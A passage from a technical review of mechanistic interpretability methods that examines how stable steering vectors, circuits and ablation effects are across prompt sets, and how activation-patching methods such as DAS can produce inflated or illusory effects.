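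The lowest average recovery Asiaee reports for any circuit is 0.959. Each reversed prompt contributes a zero to the average, so at most about 4% of prompts could be reversed. The averages don't measure overshoot, because a recovery of 3 counts the same as a recovery of 1.

He defends clipping by arguing that extreme values may come from activations the network would never normally produce. That is a reason to investigate extreme values, but clipping removes them from the average before anyone has examined them. Mueller and colleagues don't clip their similar ratio, because they can't know its best and worst values in advance. One of their two summary scores measures the distance from 1, so overshoot counts as an error.

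Unclipped ratios can be very large when the original and corrupted scores are close. If the two scores differ by only 0.1, a patch that moves the score by 0.5 has a recovery of 5. Wu and colleagues found that many of the worst circuit scores arise this way, on prompts where the model's own behaviour was weak, and don't indicate a bad circuit. A researcher can avoid the problem by reporting the change in logit difference, or by setting a wider range in advance, such as −1 to 2, and reporting how many prompts fall outside it. Under Hoeffding's bound, that range needs nine times as many tests as a range of 0 to 1.

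### Reporting the spread

Even an unclipped average can hide differences between prompts, and an equivalence test on the averages won't detect them. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2025) treats a component's effect as a random variable that depends on the prompt and the source of the patched activation, and recommends that researchers routinely report its variability. *When Does Correction Become Repair?* (2026) gives an example from the language model Qwen3-8B, where two interventions had nearly the same overall result but quite different mixtures of outcomes.

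Running more prompts narrows the confidence interval around the average effect, but the spread of effects between prompts stays roughly the same, so the interval doesn't measure that spread. For each prompt set, it would be useful to report the standard deviation of the effect, a low and a high percentile, and the share of prompts on which the effect is reversed.

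## Do measured effects stay stable when the prompts change?

How stable the effects are depends a great deal on the intervention. Steering vectors often have uneven effects even within one prompt set, while some ablations keep working when the wording, the recordings and even the kind of input change. Most of the evidence comes from trying the same intervention on several prompt sets, or checking whether the same components matter in each. This gives a rough idea of stability, but a proper test of interventional invariance would compare average effects against a margin set in advance.

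### Why an effect might vary

A measured effect may change with the prompts because an effect modifier, like the gate in the earlier toy network, changes how strongly one mechanism acts. The network may instead use different mechanisms for different prompts. Or the researcher's method may have picked a direction or circuit partly by chance, and would pick a different one on a fresh sample of the same kind of prompts.

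An effect modifier and a change of mechanism can look identical to someone who intervenes on a single activation. In the gated network, the output was Y = 2·h1·g. Compare a switching network,

Y = 2·h1·g + 2·h3·(1 − g),

where h3 is a copy of h1. In both networks, moving h1 from 0 to 1 adds 2 to the score when the gate is open and nothing when it is closed. The networks differ in what they do while the gate is closed. The gated network always outputs 0, but the switching network still outputs 2 whenever h3 is 1. So if a component stops mattering on some prompts and the model still does the task there, something else is probably doing the work.

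Chance is easier to check, because the researcher can repeat the search on another sample from the same prompt set. If results differ as much between two samples from one prompt set as they do between two prompt sets, there is no evidence that changing the prompts caused the difference.

### Steering vectors that work backwards

Early work on steering mostly reported average effects. *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan, Chanin and colleagues, 2024) examined effects on individual inputs in two chat models, Llama-2-7b-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14b-Chat. It used 40 datasets of multiple-choice questions, most of them about personality traits and opinions a model might express. Each question has one answer that matches a target behaviour and one that doesn't.

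To make a steering vector, they ran the model on each training question twice, once with the matching answer and once with the other answer. They took the difference between the two activations at the answer's position in one layer and averaged it over all the questions. They then added the vector to the activation at the last position of new questions, at strengths from −1.5 to 1.5. They scored the output as the logit of the matching answer minus the logit of the other. "Steerability" is the slope of a line fitted to this score against strength, so a steerability of 1 means that the score rises by 1 for each unit increase in strength.

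Steerability varied widely between inputs in every dataset. Some inputs were "anti-steerable", meaning the slope was negative and the vector pushed the model away from the target behaviour. In several datasets, almost half the inputs were anti-steerable. Because opposite effects partly cancel out when averaged, a researcher who reported only averages could mistake these mixed effects for a small but dependable one.

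Tan and colleagues found that part of the variation came from the answer labels. They had assigned the letters A and B at random, so the matching answer was A as often as B. Even so, the vector often worked better when the matching answer had a particular letter, such as B in a dataset about accepting correction and A in one about self-awareness. Many datasets had a similar bias towards "Yes" or "No".

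This is good evidence that the letter modifies the effect of steering, because the letters were assigned at random and so can't be a proxy for some other feature of the question. In some datasets, the letter and the choice between "Yes" and "No" accounted for much of the variation in steerability, but in others most of the variation remained unexplained.

A modifier like this can make the average effect depend on trivial details of the prompt set. Suppose a vector has a steerability of 0.7 when the matching answer is B and −0.5 when it is A. The average is 0.1 if the letters are balanced, but 0.58 if 90% of the matching answers are B. The vector may also be misnamed. If we change the output score to the logit of B minus the logit of A, its effect is 0.7 on the first kind of question and 0.5 on the second, which is much more consistent. "A vector for answering B" would then be a more accurate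 name, and Tan and colleagues suspect that some of their vectors encode features of the format instead of the behaviour.

### Steering under new instructions

Tan and colleagues also changed the prompts by adding instructions that encouraged or discouraged the target behaviour. They put these in either the user's message or the system prompt, the text that sets up a chat model before the user writes anything. In some tests they made the vector from ordinary prompts and applied it to prompts with an added instruction. In others they made it from prompts with an instruction in the system prompt and applied it to prompts with the opposite instruction in the user's message.

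Behaviours that were easy to steer on ordinary prompts usually stayed easy to steer when the prompts changed. The rank correlation between steerability on the ordinary and changed prompts was 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen. However, steering was weaker on average after the change, especially in Qwen. A rank correlation wouldn't detect this, because it compares only the order of the datasets and would still be 1 if every effect fell by half. The high correlations are therefore evidence that steerable behaviours remain steerable, but not that the effects are invariant.

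Their measure of how well a vector transfers has a similar limitation. They divided the vector's steerability on the new prompts by that of a vector made from those prompts. If both vectors worked only half as well on the new prompts as the original did on ordinary ones, the ratio would still be 1. A researcher can use the ratio to judge whether making a new vector would help, but not whether the effect has changed.

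Steering vectors transferred somewhat better when the unsteered model behaved similarly on the two kinds of prompt. The correlation between the gap in behaviour and the transfer ratio was only −0.26 for Llama and −0.46 for Qwen, but it is awkward for steering, because people usually steer a model to get behaviour it wouldn't otherwise show.

Random error in the vectors is unlikely to be the main cause of these differences. Steerability on ordinary prompts had a correlation of 0.77 between the two models, which differ in size, architecture and training data, and random errors wouldn't produce this correlation. But both models were tested on the same questions, so flaws in the datasets could have affected both. The models are also old, and multiple-choice answers may be a poor guide to how steering affects longer text.

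### What predicts reliable steering?

Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, asked what distinguishes the behaviours that steer well. The study used Llama-2-7B-Chat, 36 datasets of the same kind and the same method of making vectors. It compared steering results with two measures that researchers can calculate before steering.

The first is directional agreement, which measures how closely the individual differences between pairs of activations point in the same direction as their average, the steering vector. It uses cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. For example, one behaviour might give the differences (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1), and another might give (0.1, 1) and (0.1, −1). The averages are (1, 0) and (0.1, 0), which point in the same direction. But the cosine similarity between each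 difference and its average is above 0.99 for the first behaviour and only about 0.1 for the second, because the second behaviour's differences are nearly perpendicular to their average.

The other measure is separability, which is how far apart the activations for matching and non-matching answers lie along the steering vector, relative to their spread. Steering was more reliable in datasets that scored higher on either measure.

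Braun concludes that steering is unreliable when a single straight direction poorly approximates how the model represents the behaviour. The measures fit this explanation, but they would also be low if a dataset mixed several behaviours that each had a good direction of their own, a possibility Tan and colleagues raise, or if many of its questions were badly written. Comparing datasets can't show which explanation is correct. If Braun's is, no fixed vector would work everywhere, but if the dataset mixes behaviours, the researcher could divide it and make a vector for each part.

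The study also made vectors from seven types of training prompt. Vectors for the same behaviour pointed in clearly different directions, but the seven types performed about equally well overall and tended to succeed and fail on the same behaviours. This suggests that the wording of the training prompts is not the main reason some behaviours are hard to steer. It also means that a vector's success isn't good evidence that its exact direction is special.

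### Different templates, different circuits

Researchers who study circuits ask whether a model uses the same components for a task when the wording changes. Wu and colleagues studied this mainly with subject-verb agreement, where a model has to continue a phrase like "The book on the table" with a singular verb. They treated a circuit as a set of edges (connections between components) and kept the edges that contributed most when the input changed from a phrase that needs one verb form to one that needs the other.

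Wu and colleagues first looked for instability caused by the search method. Méloux and colleagues had found that a popular method, EAP-IG, often returns different circuits for different samples of the same prompts. EAP-IG moves the input from one phrase to another in small steps and averages the output's sensitivity to each edge, giving every step equal weight. Wu and colleagues instead weight each step by how much the edge's activation changes during that step. They show that equal weights can rank an edge above another that contributes more to the output. Their version avoids this error in networks that only add up separate branches.

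The researchers compared circuits using the Jaccard index, which is the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. Two circuits of 800 edges each that share 600 have 1,000 distinct edges between them, so their index is 0.6. The researchers drew four samples of 1,000 prompts from a pool of about 10,000 and found a circuit for each sample, keeping templates separate. The new method's circuits overlapped at least as much as those from EAP-IG. Some of the earlier instability was therefore noise that a better method can reduce.

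Changing the template had a much larger effect. Wu and colleagues took 1,000 agreement prompts from different templates and found a separate circuit in GPT-2 small for each prompt. The templates fell into two groups, with substantial overlap between circuits from the same group but almost no shared edges across groups. Circuits also depended on the template in the small language model Pythia-160M, and in two other tasks, the names task and choosing a later year. The result for GPT-2 small on the names task is less certain, because even circuits with 6,000 edges, about a fifth of the total, didn't reproduce the model's behaviour as closely as intended.

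Wu and colleagues argue that the model uses different mechanisms for different templates, and their evidence is fairly strong. If noise explained the differences between templates, the circuits should also have differed between prompts that share a template and differ only in their nouns, but those circuits were usually similar. The model also shifts towards the right verb on nearly all the prompts. In this respect it behaves like the switching network, which still performs the task when one component stops mattering.

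They conclude that finding a comprehensive circuit for a task "may be an unattainable goal", because people can write any number of templates. This depends on what counts as one task. In their template "The teachers next to the parents", the verb has to agree with the first noun, but in "The teachers that the parent" the next verb has to agree with the second. A model that handled both correctly might well use different connections for each. Wu and colleagues suggest defining a task as the set of prompts that use the same circuit. Every task would then have a single circuit by definition, but researchers don't yet have a principled way to work out which prompts belong to each task.

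One possible remedy, training models with most of their weights set to zero, produces smaller circuits but didn't make the circuits for different templates merge. In a task about closing quotation marks in computer code, the average overlap between templates was 0.31 in a sparse model and 0.37 in an ordinary model of similar quality. Both figures are well above zero, so the near-complete separation in the agreement task isn't universal.

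### Does a circuit for one prompt work on another?

Two circuits could share few edges and still be interchangeable, so low overlap alone doesn't show that an intervention will fail on new prompts. Wu and colleagues tested this on two agreement prompts, "The senators like to watch television shows and" and "The teachers the parent", whose circuits had an overlap of 0.13. In each test, the edges in the circuit responded to the prompt, while all other edges kept their values from an altered prompt that called for the opposite verb form. The score is the probability of the right verb forms minus that of the wrong ones.

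| Prompt | Full model | Its own circuit | The other prompt's circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The senators like to watch television shows and" | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.26 |
| "The teachers the parent" | 0.12 | 0.07 | −0.22 |

The second prompt's circuit worked reasonably well on the first prompt, but the first prompt's circuit failed on the second. Wu and colleagues say that it pushed the output in the opposite direction from the one intended. We can't confirm this from the figures without the score for the altered prompt, which was probably negative because that prompt favours the wrong verb forms. If the score was −0.4, for example, the first prompt's circuit moved the output in the right direction but not far enough. A single pair of prompts also can't show how often transfer fails, only that it sometimes does.

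### Circuit stability and generalisation

A Jaccard index counts an edge as absent if it falls just short of the cutoff. Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, avoids the cutoff by giving every edge a number. For a part s of a task, such as adding two-digit numbers, the number for edge e is

c_s(e) = E[L(without e) − L(with e)],

where L is the output score and the average is over prompts in s. This is the average effect of ablating the edge. The full list of these numbers is a "soft circuit". A model is ε-circuit stable if

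E[K(c_s, c_s′)] > ε

for every way of dividing up the task that the researcher considers. Here s and s′ are two parts drawn at random, with common parts drawn more often, and K measures how similar their soft circuits are. Two particular parts are α-equivalent if K is at least α.

This is close to testing interventional invariance for every edge at once, except that Sun uses rank correlation for K, so a model would count as perfectly stable even if every edge's effect were half as large in one part of the task as in another. The measure could also understate stability if most edges have effects near zero. Their order may then be largely random, which would lower the correlation even if the important edges had the same effects throughout.

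The main experiment used addition in gemma-2-2b, a model with about 79,000 edges. Sun divided the problems into 64 parts according to how many digits each number had, from one to eight. With a threshold of 0.6, the parts formed roughly five families:

- both numbers have the same length
- the lengths differ by one digit
- the first number is longer
- the second number is longer
- the second number has a single digit.

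At a threshold of 0.4 they all belonged to one family, so the circuits had a good deal in common.

Gemma-2-2b tended to add more accurately when the longer number came first, and in some cases swapping the numbers changed its accuracy by more than 20%. Order would make no difference to a model that had fully learned addition. The model's behaviour therefore differs between the families, as its circuits do. This fits de Varda and colleagues' earlier finding that models tend to fail on worded arithmetic when they make little use of the circuit for numerals.

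Sun interprets the families as different mechanisms. Noise is unlikely to sort the problems so neatly by length, but an effect modifier might. Longer numbers could change how strongly the same edges act, which could reorder the edges even if the model uses the same procedure.

A second experiment shows why instability isn't always a fault. In it, phi-1.5, another small language model, evaluated expressions made from "True", "False" and logical operators. When the only operator was "not", parentheses made no difference to the answer, but the model used measurably different circuits when they were present, and its accuracy fell by 40%. When the expressions also contained "and", parentheses could change the answer, so a competent model should process expressions with and without them differently. The circuits differed here too, but without a similar drop in accuracy. We can't tell from the stability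 score which differences are harmful unless we already know what the task requires.

Sun also found that asking Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B to reason step by step made their circuits more stable and their answers more accurate when they judged whether sentences about sports were plausible. But the five groups of prompts were random divisions of one dataset, so they differed only by sampling variation. Step-by-step reasoning might have made the measurements less noisy without making the models' methods more consistent across different kinds of prompt.

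### Ablations that survive new wording

*Concentrated Causal Influence, Distributed Diagnostic Information* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the best evidence of stable effects. It studies models that accept both speech and text. The models received a person's description of a picture as speech or text and classified the speaker as cognitively healthy or impaired.

For each model and type of input, they selected two groups of neurons, one more often active for healthy speakers and the other for impaired speakers. Each group contained 0.5% of the neurons in the model's feedforward layers, which process each position separately. They set a group's activations to zero and compared the effect with that of zeroing 20 random groups with the same number of neurons in each layer. This control is useful because disabling any group of that size might change some answers.

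Five of the eight models performed well enough to study. Of their 24 groups of neurons, seven had clearly larger effects than the random groups, and all seven shifted the answers in the expected direction. The four strongest changed the log-odds of "impaired" versus "healthy" by 1.6 to 2.6 on average, while the matched random groups averaged no more than 0.17. In Kimi-Audio, disabling one group of "healthy" neurons reversed 88% of the correct "healthy" answers, compared with 16% for random neurons.

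All four groups still had larger effects than the random groups when Zhao and colleagues paraphrased the prompt, and when they labelled the answers with numbers instead of letters. A group could lose half its effect and still pass this test, so passing shows only that the effect persists, which is weaker than interventional invariance.

They also tested the same groups of neurons on other types of input. The table shows how much disabling each group changed the average probability of "impaired". An annotated transcript also marks pauses and other disfluencies.

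| Neurons, and the input used to choose them | Transcript only | Speech only | Speech and transcript | Speech and annotated transcript |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-Audio, "healthy" (speech and annotated transcript) | +0.25 | +0.27 | +0.24 | +0.27 |
| MiniCPM-o-4.5, "impaired" (speech) | −0.18 | −0.21 | −0.20 | −0.12 |
| MiniCPM-o-4.5, "impaired" (speech and transcript) | −0.24 | −0.22 | −0.25 | −0.11 |
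| Qwen3-Omni-30B, "healthy" (speech and transcript) | +0.22 | +0.11 | +0.14 | +0.09 |

The effect in Kimi-Audio is stable across prompts, with a range of only about 0.03. In Qwen3-Omni-30B, the direction stays the same, but the largest effect is more than twice the smallest. Some of this variation may come from the score, since the same change in log-odds moves a probability less when that probability is near 0 or 1. Three of the four groups also beat their random controls on a second collection of recordings, made remotely and under different conditions.

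The effects were also fairly consistent between individual recordings. For the eight groups that Zhao and colleagues examined in detail, ablation moved 79% to 100% of recordings in the expected direction, whereas the worst steering vectors produced near-even splits. In the four strongest groups, a constant shift in log-odds accounted for 61% to 91% of the mean squared change. The models still ranked the recordings in much the same order, so these neurons mainly push the decision towards one answer and contribute less to telling healthy speakers from impaired ones.

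The total effect can also be more stable than the path it takes through the network. In two of the models, Zhao and colleagues disabled neurons at only some positions in the prompt. The effects were strongest at the question and answer options, which came after the recording. This pattern held when they paraphrased the text but weakened when they used numbered options. The new labels might therefore undermine a claim about where these neurons influence the decision, but they wouldn't undermine the claim that the neurons influence it.

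The result depended on the intervention, even for the same neurons. Steering these neurons towards their average activations for one class shifted the decisions, but no more than steering in random directions of the same size. The later tests focused on the four strongest ablations, so the study shows that stable effects exist but not that they are typical.

### Directions chosen for staying constant

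Another approach is to look for stability first and intervene afterwards. Dasgupta, Tanvir and Zhong (2026), in *Invariant Features in Language Models*, searched for directions whose activations change when the meaning of a sentence changes but not when only its wording does. For each direction v they calculated

λ(v) = (average squared change along v when the meaning changes) / (average squared change along v when only the wording changes),

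and kept the directions with the largest values, adding a small constant to the calculation to keep it numerically stable. They did this separately for 1,400 groups of sentences. Each group had an original, such as "What is the official language of France?", with 20 paraphrases and 20 sentences that meant something else. They used half of these variants to find the directions and the other half to test them.

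This kind of stability concerns the activation's own value, which stays about the same when a sentence is reworded. It differs from both observational and interventional invariance because the value could stay constant without predicting the output or affecting it. Dasgupta and colleagues therefore needed an intervention to find out whether the directions affect the output.

The researchers replaced the original sentence's activation along the chosen directions with another sentence's. They measured the change in the model's next-word predictions using KL divergence, which is zero if the probabilities stay the same. Across nine models, the divergence was 0.03 to 0.05 when the replacement came from a paraphrase, 0.34 to 0.43 when it came from a sentence in the same group with a different meaning, and 0.97 to 0.99 when it came from a sentence in another group.

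The low figures for paraphrases are less informative than they look. If an activation barely changes between two paraphrases, swapping its value between them will hardly change the output, whatever the activation's role. The larger figures for sentences with a different meaning are better evidence, because they show that changing these directions can affect the output. But those replacements also change the activation more, and a larger change along almost any direction might affect the output more.

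As a partial control, Dasgupta and colleagues swapped the part of the activation outside their chosen directions. In the model for which they plot the results, this also changed the output, by similar amounts whether the replacement came from a paraphrase or from a sentence with a different meaning. The chosen directions therefore seem more specific to meaning than the rest of the activation, though the rest also affects the output.

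In *Invariant Atoms*, a follow-up from September 2026, Ahtesham and Zhong learn one set of directions for many sentences and represent each change in meaning as a combination of a few of them. The training objective penalises any response to paraphrases, so some stability is built in, but they report that it extends to styles of paraphrase absent from training. They also report that intervening on the directions changes the model's predictions.

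A direct test of interventional invariance would set the chosen directions to the same new value in every paraphrase of a sentence, then check whether the output changes in the same way each time. KL divergence alone wouldn't be enough, because it measures how much the predictions change, not which words become more likely. Two paraphrases could have the same KL divergence even if the intervention made "euro" more likely in one and "Paris" more likely in the other.

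## Can a stable effect come from something the network does not do by itself?

An intervention can put a network into a state that no input produces. The later layers still process that state with the same fixed weights, so its effect on the output can be the same in every prompt set. Such an effect shows what the network would do in that state, but not what it does without the intervention.

### A dormant pathway

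Suppose a layer has two activations, a1 and a2. Activation a1 is 1 on some inputs and −1 on others, but no later layer uses it. The network's output score equals a2, which is 0 on every input.

A researcher patches the direction d = (1, 1)/√2, an equal mix of the two activations, from an input with a1 = 1 into one with a1 = −1. The states on the two inputs are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), so they differ by (2, 0). The part of this difference that lies along d is (1, 1), and adding it to (−1, 0) gives (0, 1). The second activation and the output are now both 1.

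| What the researcher patches | Change to the state | New state | Effect on the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| a1 alone | (2, 0) | (1, 0) | 0 |
| a2 alone | (0, 0) | (−1, 0) | 0 |
| The equal mix | (1, 1) | (0, 1) | +1 |
| The direction at right angles to the mix | (1, −1) | (0, −1) | −1 |
| The whole state | (2, 0) | (1, 0) | 0 |

The mix has an effect because a1 differs between the inputs and a2 can influence the output, though neither does both. Makelov, Lange and Nanda call this an "interpretability illusion" in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023). They call a direction like a1 causally disconnected and one like a2 dormant.

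Moving the mix from its value on one kind of input to its value on the other raises the score by exactly 1 on every input in every prompt set. This satisfies the definition of interventional invariance, including the condition that the effect isn't zero. Testing on new prompts can't reveal the problem, because a2 is 0 on all of them.

Someone watching this network would at least notice that its output never changes, but the toy network that Makelov and colleagues use lacks even that clue. It takes a number x and has three activations, (x, 0, x). It outputs twice the second activation plus the third, so the output is x. Patching an equal mix of the first two activations from an input x′ makes the output x′, as patching the third would. The mix also predicts the output perfectly on every input, so it passes both invariance tests in any prompt set, even though the network normally sends x to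 the output through the third activation.

### The same pattern in GPT-2 small

Makelov and colleagues then used the names task to look for dormant pathways in GPT-2 small. Heads in layers 7 and 8 signal whether the repeated name came first or second, and later heads use this signal to copy the other name. The signal travels along the residual stream, a running total to which every layer adds its output. Wang and colleagues had found no significant contribution from the feedforward part of layer 8, so it is a good place to look for a misleading result.

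The researchers used DAS to find one direction in that feedforward layer and another in the residual stream just after it. They patched each direction between sentences that differed only in the order of the names. The table gives the average share of the logit difference that each patch removed. At 0%, the patch leaves the logit difference unchanged on average, and above 100%, the wrong name has the higher logit on average.

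| What they patched | Feedforward layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| The whole activation vector | −8% | 123.6% |
| The direction found by DAS | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Only the part of that direction that later computation reads | 13.5% | 127.5% |

The feedforward layer has 3,072 activations but only 768 outputs, so at least three-quarters of its dimensions can't affect anything later. When Makelov and colleagues removed the part of the direction in those dimensions, the direction lost most of its effect. Patching the whole layer made the model slightly more confident in the right name. We would expect this if the direction mixes a disconnected part with a dormant part. In the residual stream, removing the unread part made little difference.

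The test sentences used different names, objects, places and templates from the training sentences, so the feedforward result isn't simply overfitting. Makelov and colleagues also found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the layer's weights with random numbers, so a successful patch there doesn't depend on anything the layer has learned.

They found a similar pattern in how GPT-2 XL recalls facts. Patching one direction could make the model output Rome as the Eiffel Tower's location, but patching the whole feedforward layer had a negligible effect. They argue that this explains why small edits to a layer's weights can change a fact even in layers that don't seem to store it.

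### Illusion or discovery?

Several of the researchers who developed DAS objected. In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) accept that such effects occur but reject the word "illusion". They argue that a network's activations naturally vary in directions that later layers ignore, and that there is no reason to expect a meaningful direction to exclude those dimensions. They would regard a well-supported case as "interesting evidence of latent causal structure rather than a worrisome illusion".

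The test can also reject a good direction. In the three-activation network, the third activation carries x to the output. But if we remove the part of its direction that the output ignores, patching along what is left has only 20% of the original effect. When we patch from an input of 5 into an input of 1, the output is then 1.8 instead of 5.

This figure depends on leaving the trimmed direction shorter than the original. If we rescale it to length 1, it has the full effect again, but so does the trimmed version of the misleading mix. The output depends on only one direction in this network, so trimming either the original or the mix leaves that direction. The test therefore can't distinguish them here, but it has more outputs to use in GPT-2 small, where the layer has 768.

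Wu and colleagues are less convincing about the names task. Patching the feedforward direction flipped only 4.2% of answers, which they interpret as a failure to find any structure. They add that a patch can halve the logit difference without mattering, for example by lowering the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025. But the average logit difference of about 3.5 means odds of about 33 to 1 for the right name. Removing 46.7% of that difference lowers the odds to about 6.5 to 1. A few components with effects of this size could together change the answer.

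Their criticism of the experiment on facts is stronger. Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on that same pair. A direction trained this way might not work for any other fact, so the experiment can't show that dormant pathways have stable effects.

Another possible explanation of the feedforward result is that the layer contains two real mechanisms that normally cancel out, and the patch separates them. In the two-activation example, these would be the mix, with an effect of +1, and the direction at right angles to it, with an effect of −1. Makelov and colleagues think this is implausible, because the same algebra would put a cancelling pair in nearly every feedforward layer between two components that communicate. The result with random weights supports them, since a layer of random numbers can't have learned two balanced mechanisms.

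Both sides can agree that patching the direction changes the output, which is useful to know for steering the model. But the patch alone is poor evidence that GPT-2 small uses the direction to choose a name, no matter how many templates it works on.

### Why a part can have more effect than the whole

The whole activation vector contains every direction within it, so it is odd that patching one direction can change the output more than patching everything. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, explain when this happens. Let Δ be the difference between the states on the two inputs, and let w be the gradient of the output score with respect to the activations. To first order, meaning that we treat the later layers as linear over the size of the patch, the effect of patching along a direction d of length 1 is

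effect(d) = (w · d)(d · Δ).

The first factor is how strongly the output responds to movement along d, and the second is how far the patch moves the state along d. In the two-activation example, w is (0, 1) and Δ is (2, 0). For the mix, the factors are 1/√2 and √2, so the effect is 1. For the perpendicular direction, they are −1/√2 and √2, so the effect is −1.

The effects of patching each direction in a complete perpendicular set add up to w · Δ, the effect of patching the whole state. One direction can therefore have a larger effect than the whole state only if the other directions have a negative total effect. This can happen even if the direction doesn't isolate a feature more cleanly.

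The best direction for changing the output lies halfway between w and Δ. If the angle between them is θ, its effect is

½(1 + 1/cos θ)

times that of the whole state. At 60° this is 1.5. Tanyel and Ayvaz measured the angle at the last state before the output, on tasks with two possible answers, and found a median of 79.7°, for which the formula gives about 3.3. At 90°, as in the two-activation example, the whole state has no effect but the best direction still does.

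### How training inflates an effect

Researchers usually train DAS with cross-entropy, a loss that falls as the target answer becomes more probable, so it keeps rewarding a larger effect even beyond what the network would produce on the other input. Tanyel and Ayvaz compared cross-entropy with a squared error, which is lowest when the patch changes the score by exactly as much as switching the whole input does. They used 90 tasks and 14 models ranging from 124 million to 32 billion parameters.

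They started with the last state before the output, where patching the whole state must have exactly the same effect as switching the input. In 1,124 combinations of model and task, some direction had a larger effect than this. Training with cross-entropy found such a direction in 1,096 of them, and its median effect was 1.6 to 3 times that of the whole state, depending on the model. Training from the same starting points with squared error gave directions whose effects were typically within about 3% of the whole state's.

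New prompts didn't reliably expose the inflated effects. On held-out templates for the names task with two names, the effect of the cross-entropy direction still exceeded that of the whole state in all 13 cases. Elsewhere, a new template or grammatical construction often removed the excess.

The researchers also tested sites in the six smallest models, where a site is one part of the sentence at one layer. Cross-entropy directions had a significantly larger effect than the whole state at 16,489 of 18,221 sites. At 4,300 sites, the whole state had no detectable positive effect but the learned direction did. Most of these effects were small, and the median was 4% of the effect of switching the input.

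Patching the DAS direction sometimes had a much larger effect than patching the whole state. When Qwen2.5-0.5B judged a movie review, patching the whole state at the verb "cherished" in layer 10 had 9% of the effect of switching the input, while patching the direction had 86%. When Tanyel and Ayvaz kept all later attention patterns as they were in the unpatched run, the direction's effect also fell to 9%. The direction had worked mainly by making the last word attend more to the verb. Across all sites, freezing attention removed 58% of the amount by which the direction's effect exceeded the whole state's, but only 10% of the whole state's effect.

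Using the effect of switching the input as the target for a squared error didn't remove the excess inside the network, because a single site normally produces only part of that effect. The excess mostly disappeared only when the target was the effect of the whole state at the same site. This is good evidence that the objective determines the size of a learned effect, but not that the retrained direction is right, because the training target fixed the size in advance.

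### Whole-state patching as a reference

Whole-state patching learns nothing, so its effect can't come from a training objective. Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend using it as a reference for any learned direction:

1. Measure the effect of patching the whole state at the same site. Also measure how much the site adds when another part of the sentence is patched with it, and use whichever contribution is larger.
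2. Divide the learned effect by this reference. If the ratio is clearly above 1, attribute the excess to the training objective.
3. If the reference isn't clearly above zero but the learned effect is, don't treat the learned effect as evidence that the network uses the site.

They also recommend freezing attention in every case to see how much of the learned effect depends on it. All of this takes at most five patched runs per pair of test inputs.

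The check matters for published results. The CausalGym benchmark ranks methods for finding features by the size of the effects they produce. At every model size, the median score of DAS is two to three times that of whole-state patching. That lead may be due more to what DAS optimizes for than to how well it finds features.

However, the check compares only the sizes of effects. In the three-activation network, the misleading mix has exactly the same effect as the whole state, so it would pass. An excess also doesn't prove that a direction is misleading. The residual-stream direction in GPT-2 small removed 140.7% of the logit difference, compared with 123.6% for the whole state, yet Makelov and colleagues have good evidence that the model uses it.

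The reference can also be near zero because two mechanisms really cancel out. Suppose the output of the earlier toy network were 2·h1 − 2·h2, and a researcher patched between inputs that differ in both u and v. Patching the whole state would have no effect, although h1 and h2 both matter. New prompts help here because the researcher can find inputs that differ only in u, whereas in the dormant example a2 doesn't change on any input.

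Tanyel and Ayvaz made this kind of comparison on six subject-verb agreement tasks. The sentences in each original pair differed both in the noun and in whether it was singular or plural. On new pairs that differed only in number, the cross-entropy direction still exceeded the whole state in all 84 combinations of model and task, by about as much as before. Cancellation between the two changes therefore doesn't explain the excess in these tasks.

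### How far do interventions leave natural states?

Patching can produce an unnatural state even when every value comes from a natural one. Suppose the natural states fill a disc of radius 1. If we take the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1), we get (1, 1), which is outside the disc. Grant, Han and colleagues prove in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) that patching individual coordinates will eventually produce a state outside any convex shape except a box aligned with those coordinates.

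They also tested three methods in Llama-based language models: adding the average difference between two conditions, replacing an activation with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction of it, and a version of DAS. With all three, the modified states were further from natural ones than two sets of natural states were from each other. The measurements compare whole groups of states, so they don't show what share of individual interventions produces states outside the natural range. But they suggest that the problem isn't confined to DAS.

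Leaving that range isn't always a problem. Grant and colleagues call a departure harmless if it doesn't affect later computation. For example, if later layers depend only on whether an activation is positive, changing it from 3 to 1 can't affect the output, even if 1 never occurs with the other activations on that prompt. Whether this is harmless depends on the claim, because a departure that doesn't affect the output could still matter to a claim about an intermediate layer.

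A departure from natural states is pernicious if it activates a hidden pathway, meaning one that is inactive on those states. Grant and colleagues illustrate this with a small network that sorts inputs into classes A and B, each with two natural states. The network chooses class A when the total from three hidden units is positive. Adding the average difference between the classes makes it classify both B states as A, so the intervention seems to work perfectly, but one of them becomes A only because the third unit switches on, which it does for none of the four natural states.

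The same intervention can also have a different effect on other prompts. In an extended version of the network, the modified state is still classified as A when a context variable is below 0.75, but as a third class, C, above 0.75. Natural states never produce C when the variable is below 1. More varied prompt sets could reveal such hidden pathways, though a researcher can't test every context.

Grant and colleagues add a penalty to DAS training to keep patched states closer to natural ones. If a patch should produce a state that represents "the first name is repeated", they average natural states in which the first name is repeated and penalise the patched state for its distance from that average. In the two-activation example, this would favour patching a1 alone, which gives the natural state (1, 0) and correctly shows no effect.

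In a 7-billion-parameter language model, a small penalty kept interventions closer to natural states without making them less accurate. On artificial data, directions trained with the penalty alone also worked better on classes absent from training. Across those runs, accuracy on new classes tended to be lower when the departure from natural states was larger, which fits the idea that unnatural states make effects less stable.

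The penalty applies equally to harmless and pernicious departures, and Grant and colleagues say they have no reliable way to tell them apart. It also relies on the assumption that an average of natural states is a sensible target. In their example with classes A and B, the average of the two A states gives a total of zero, so the network wouldn't classify it as A.

### Maps that fit almost any explanation

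Some features may not lie along the straight directions that DAS looks for, so a researcher might allow a non-linear alignment map. This map converts the activations into new coordinates, the researcher patches one of them, and the inverse map converts the result back.

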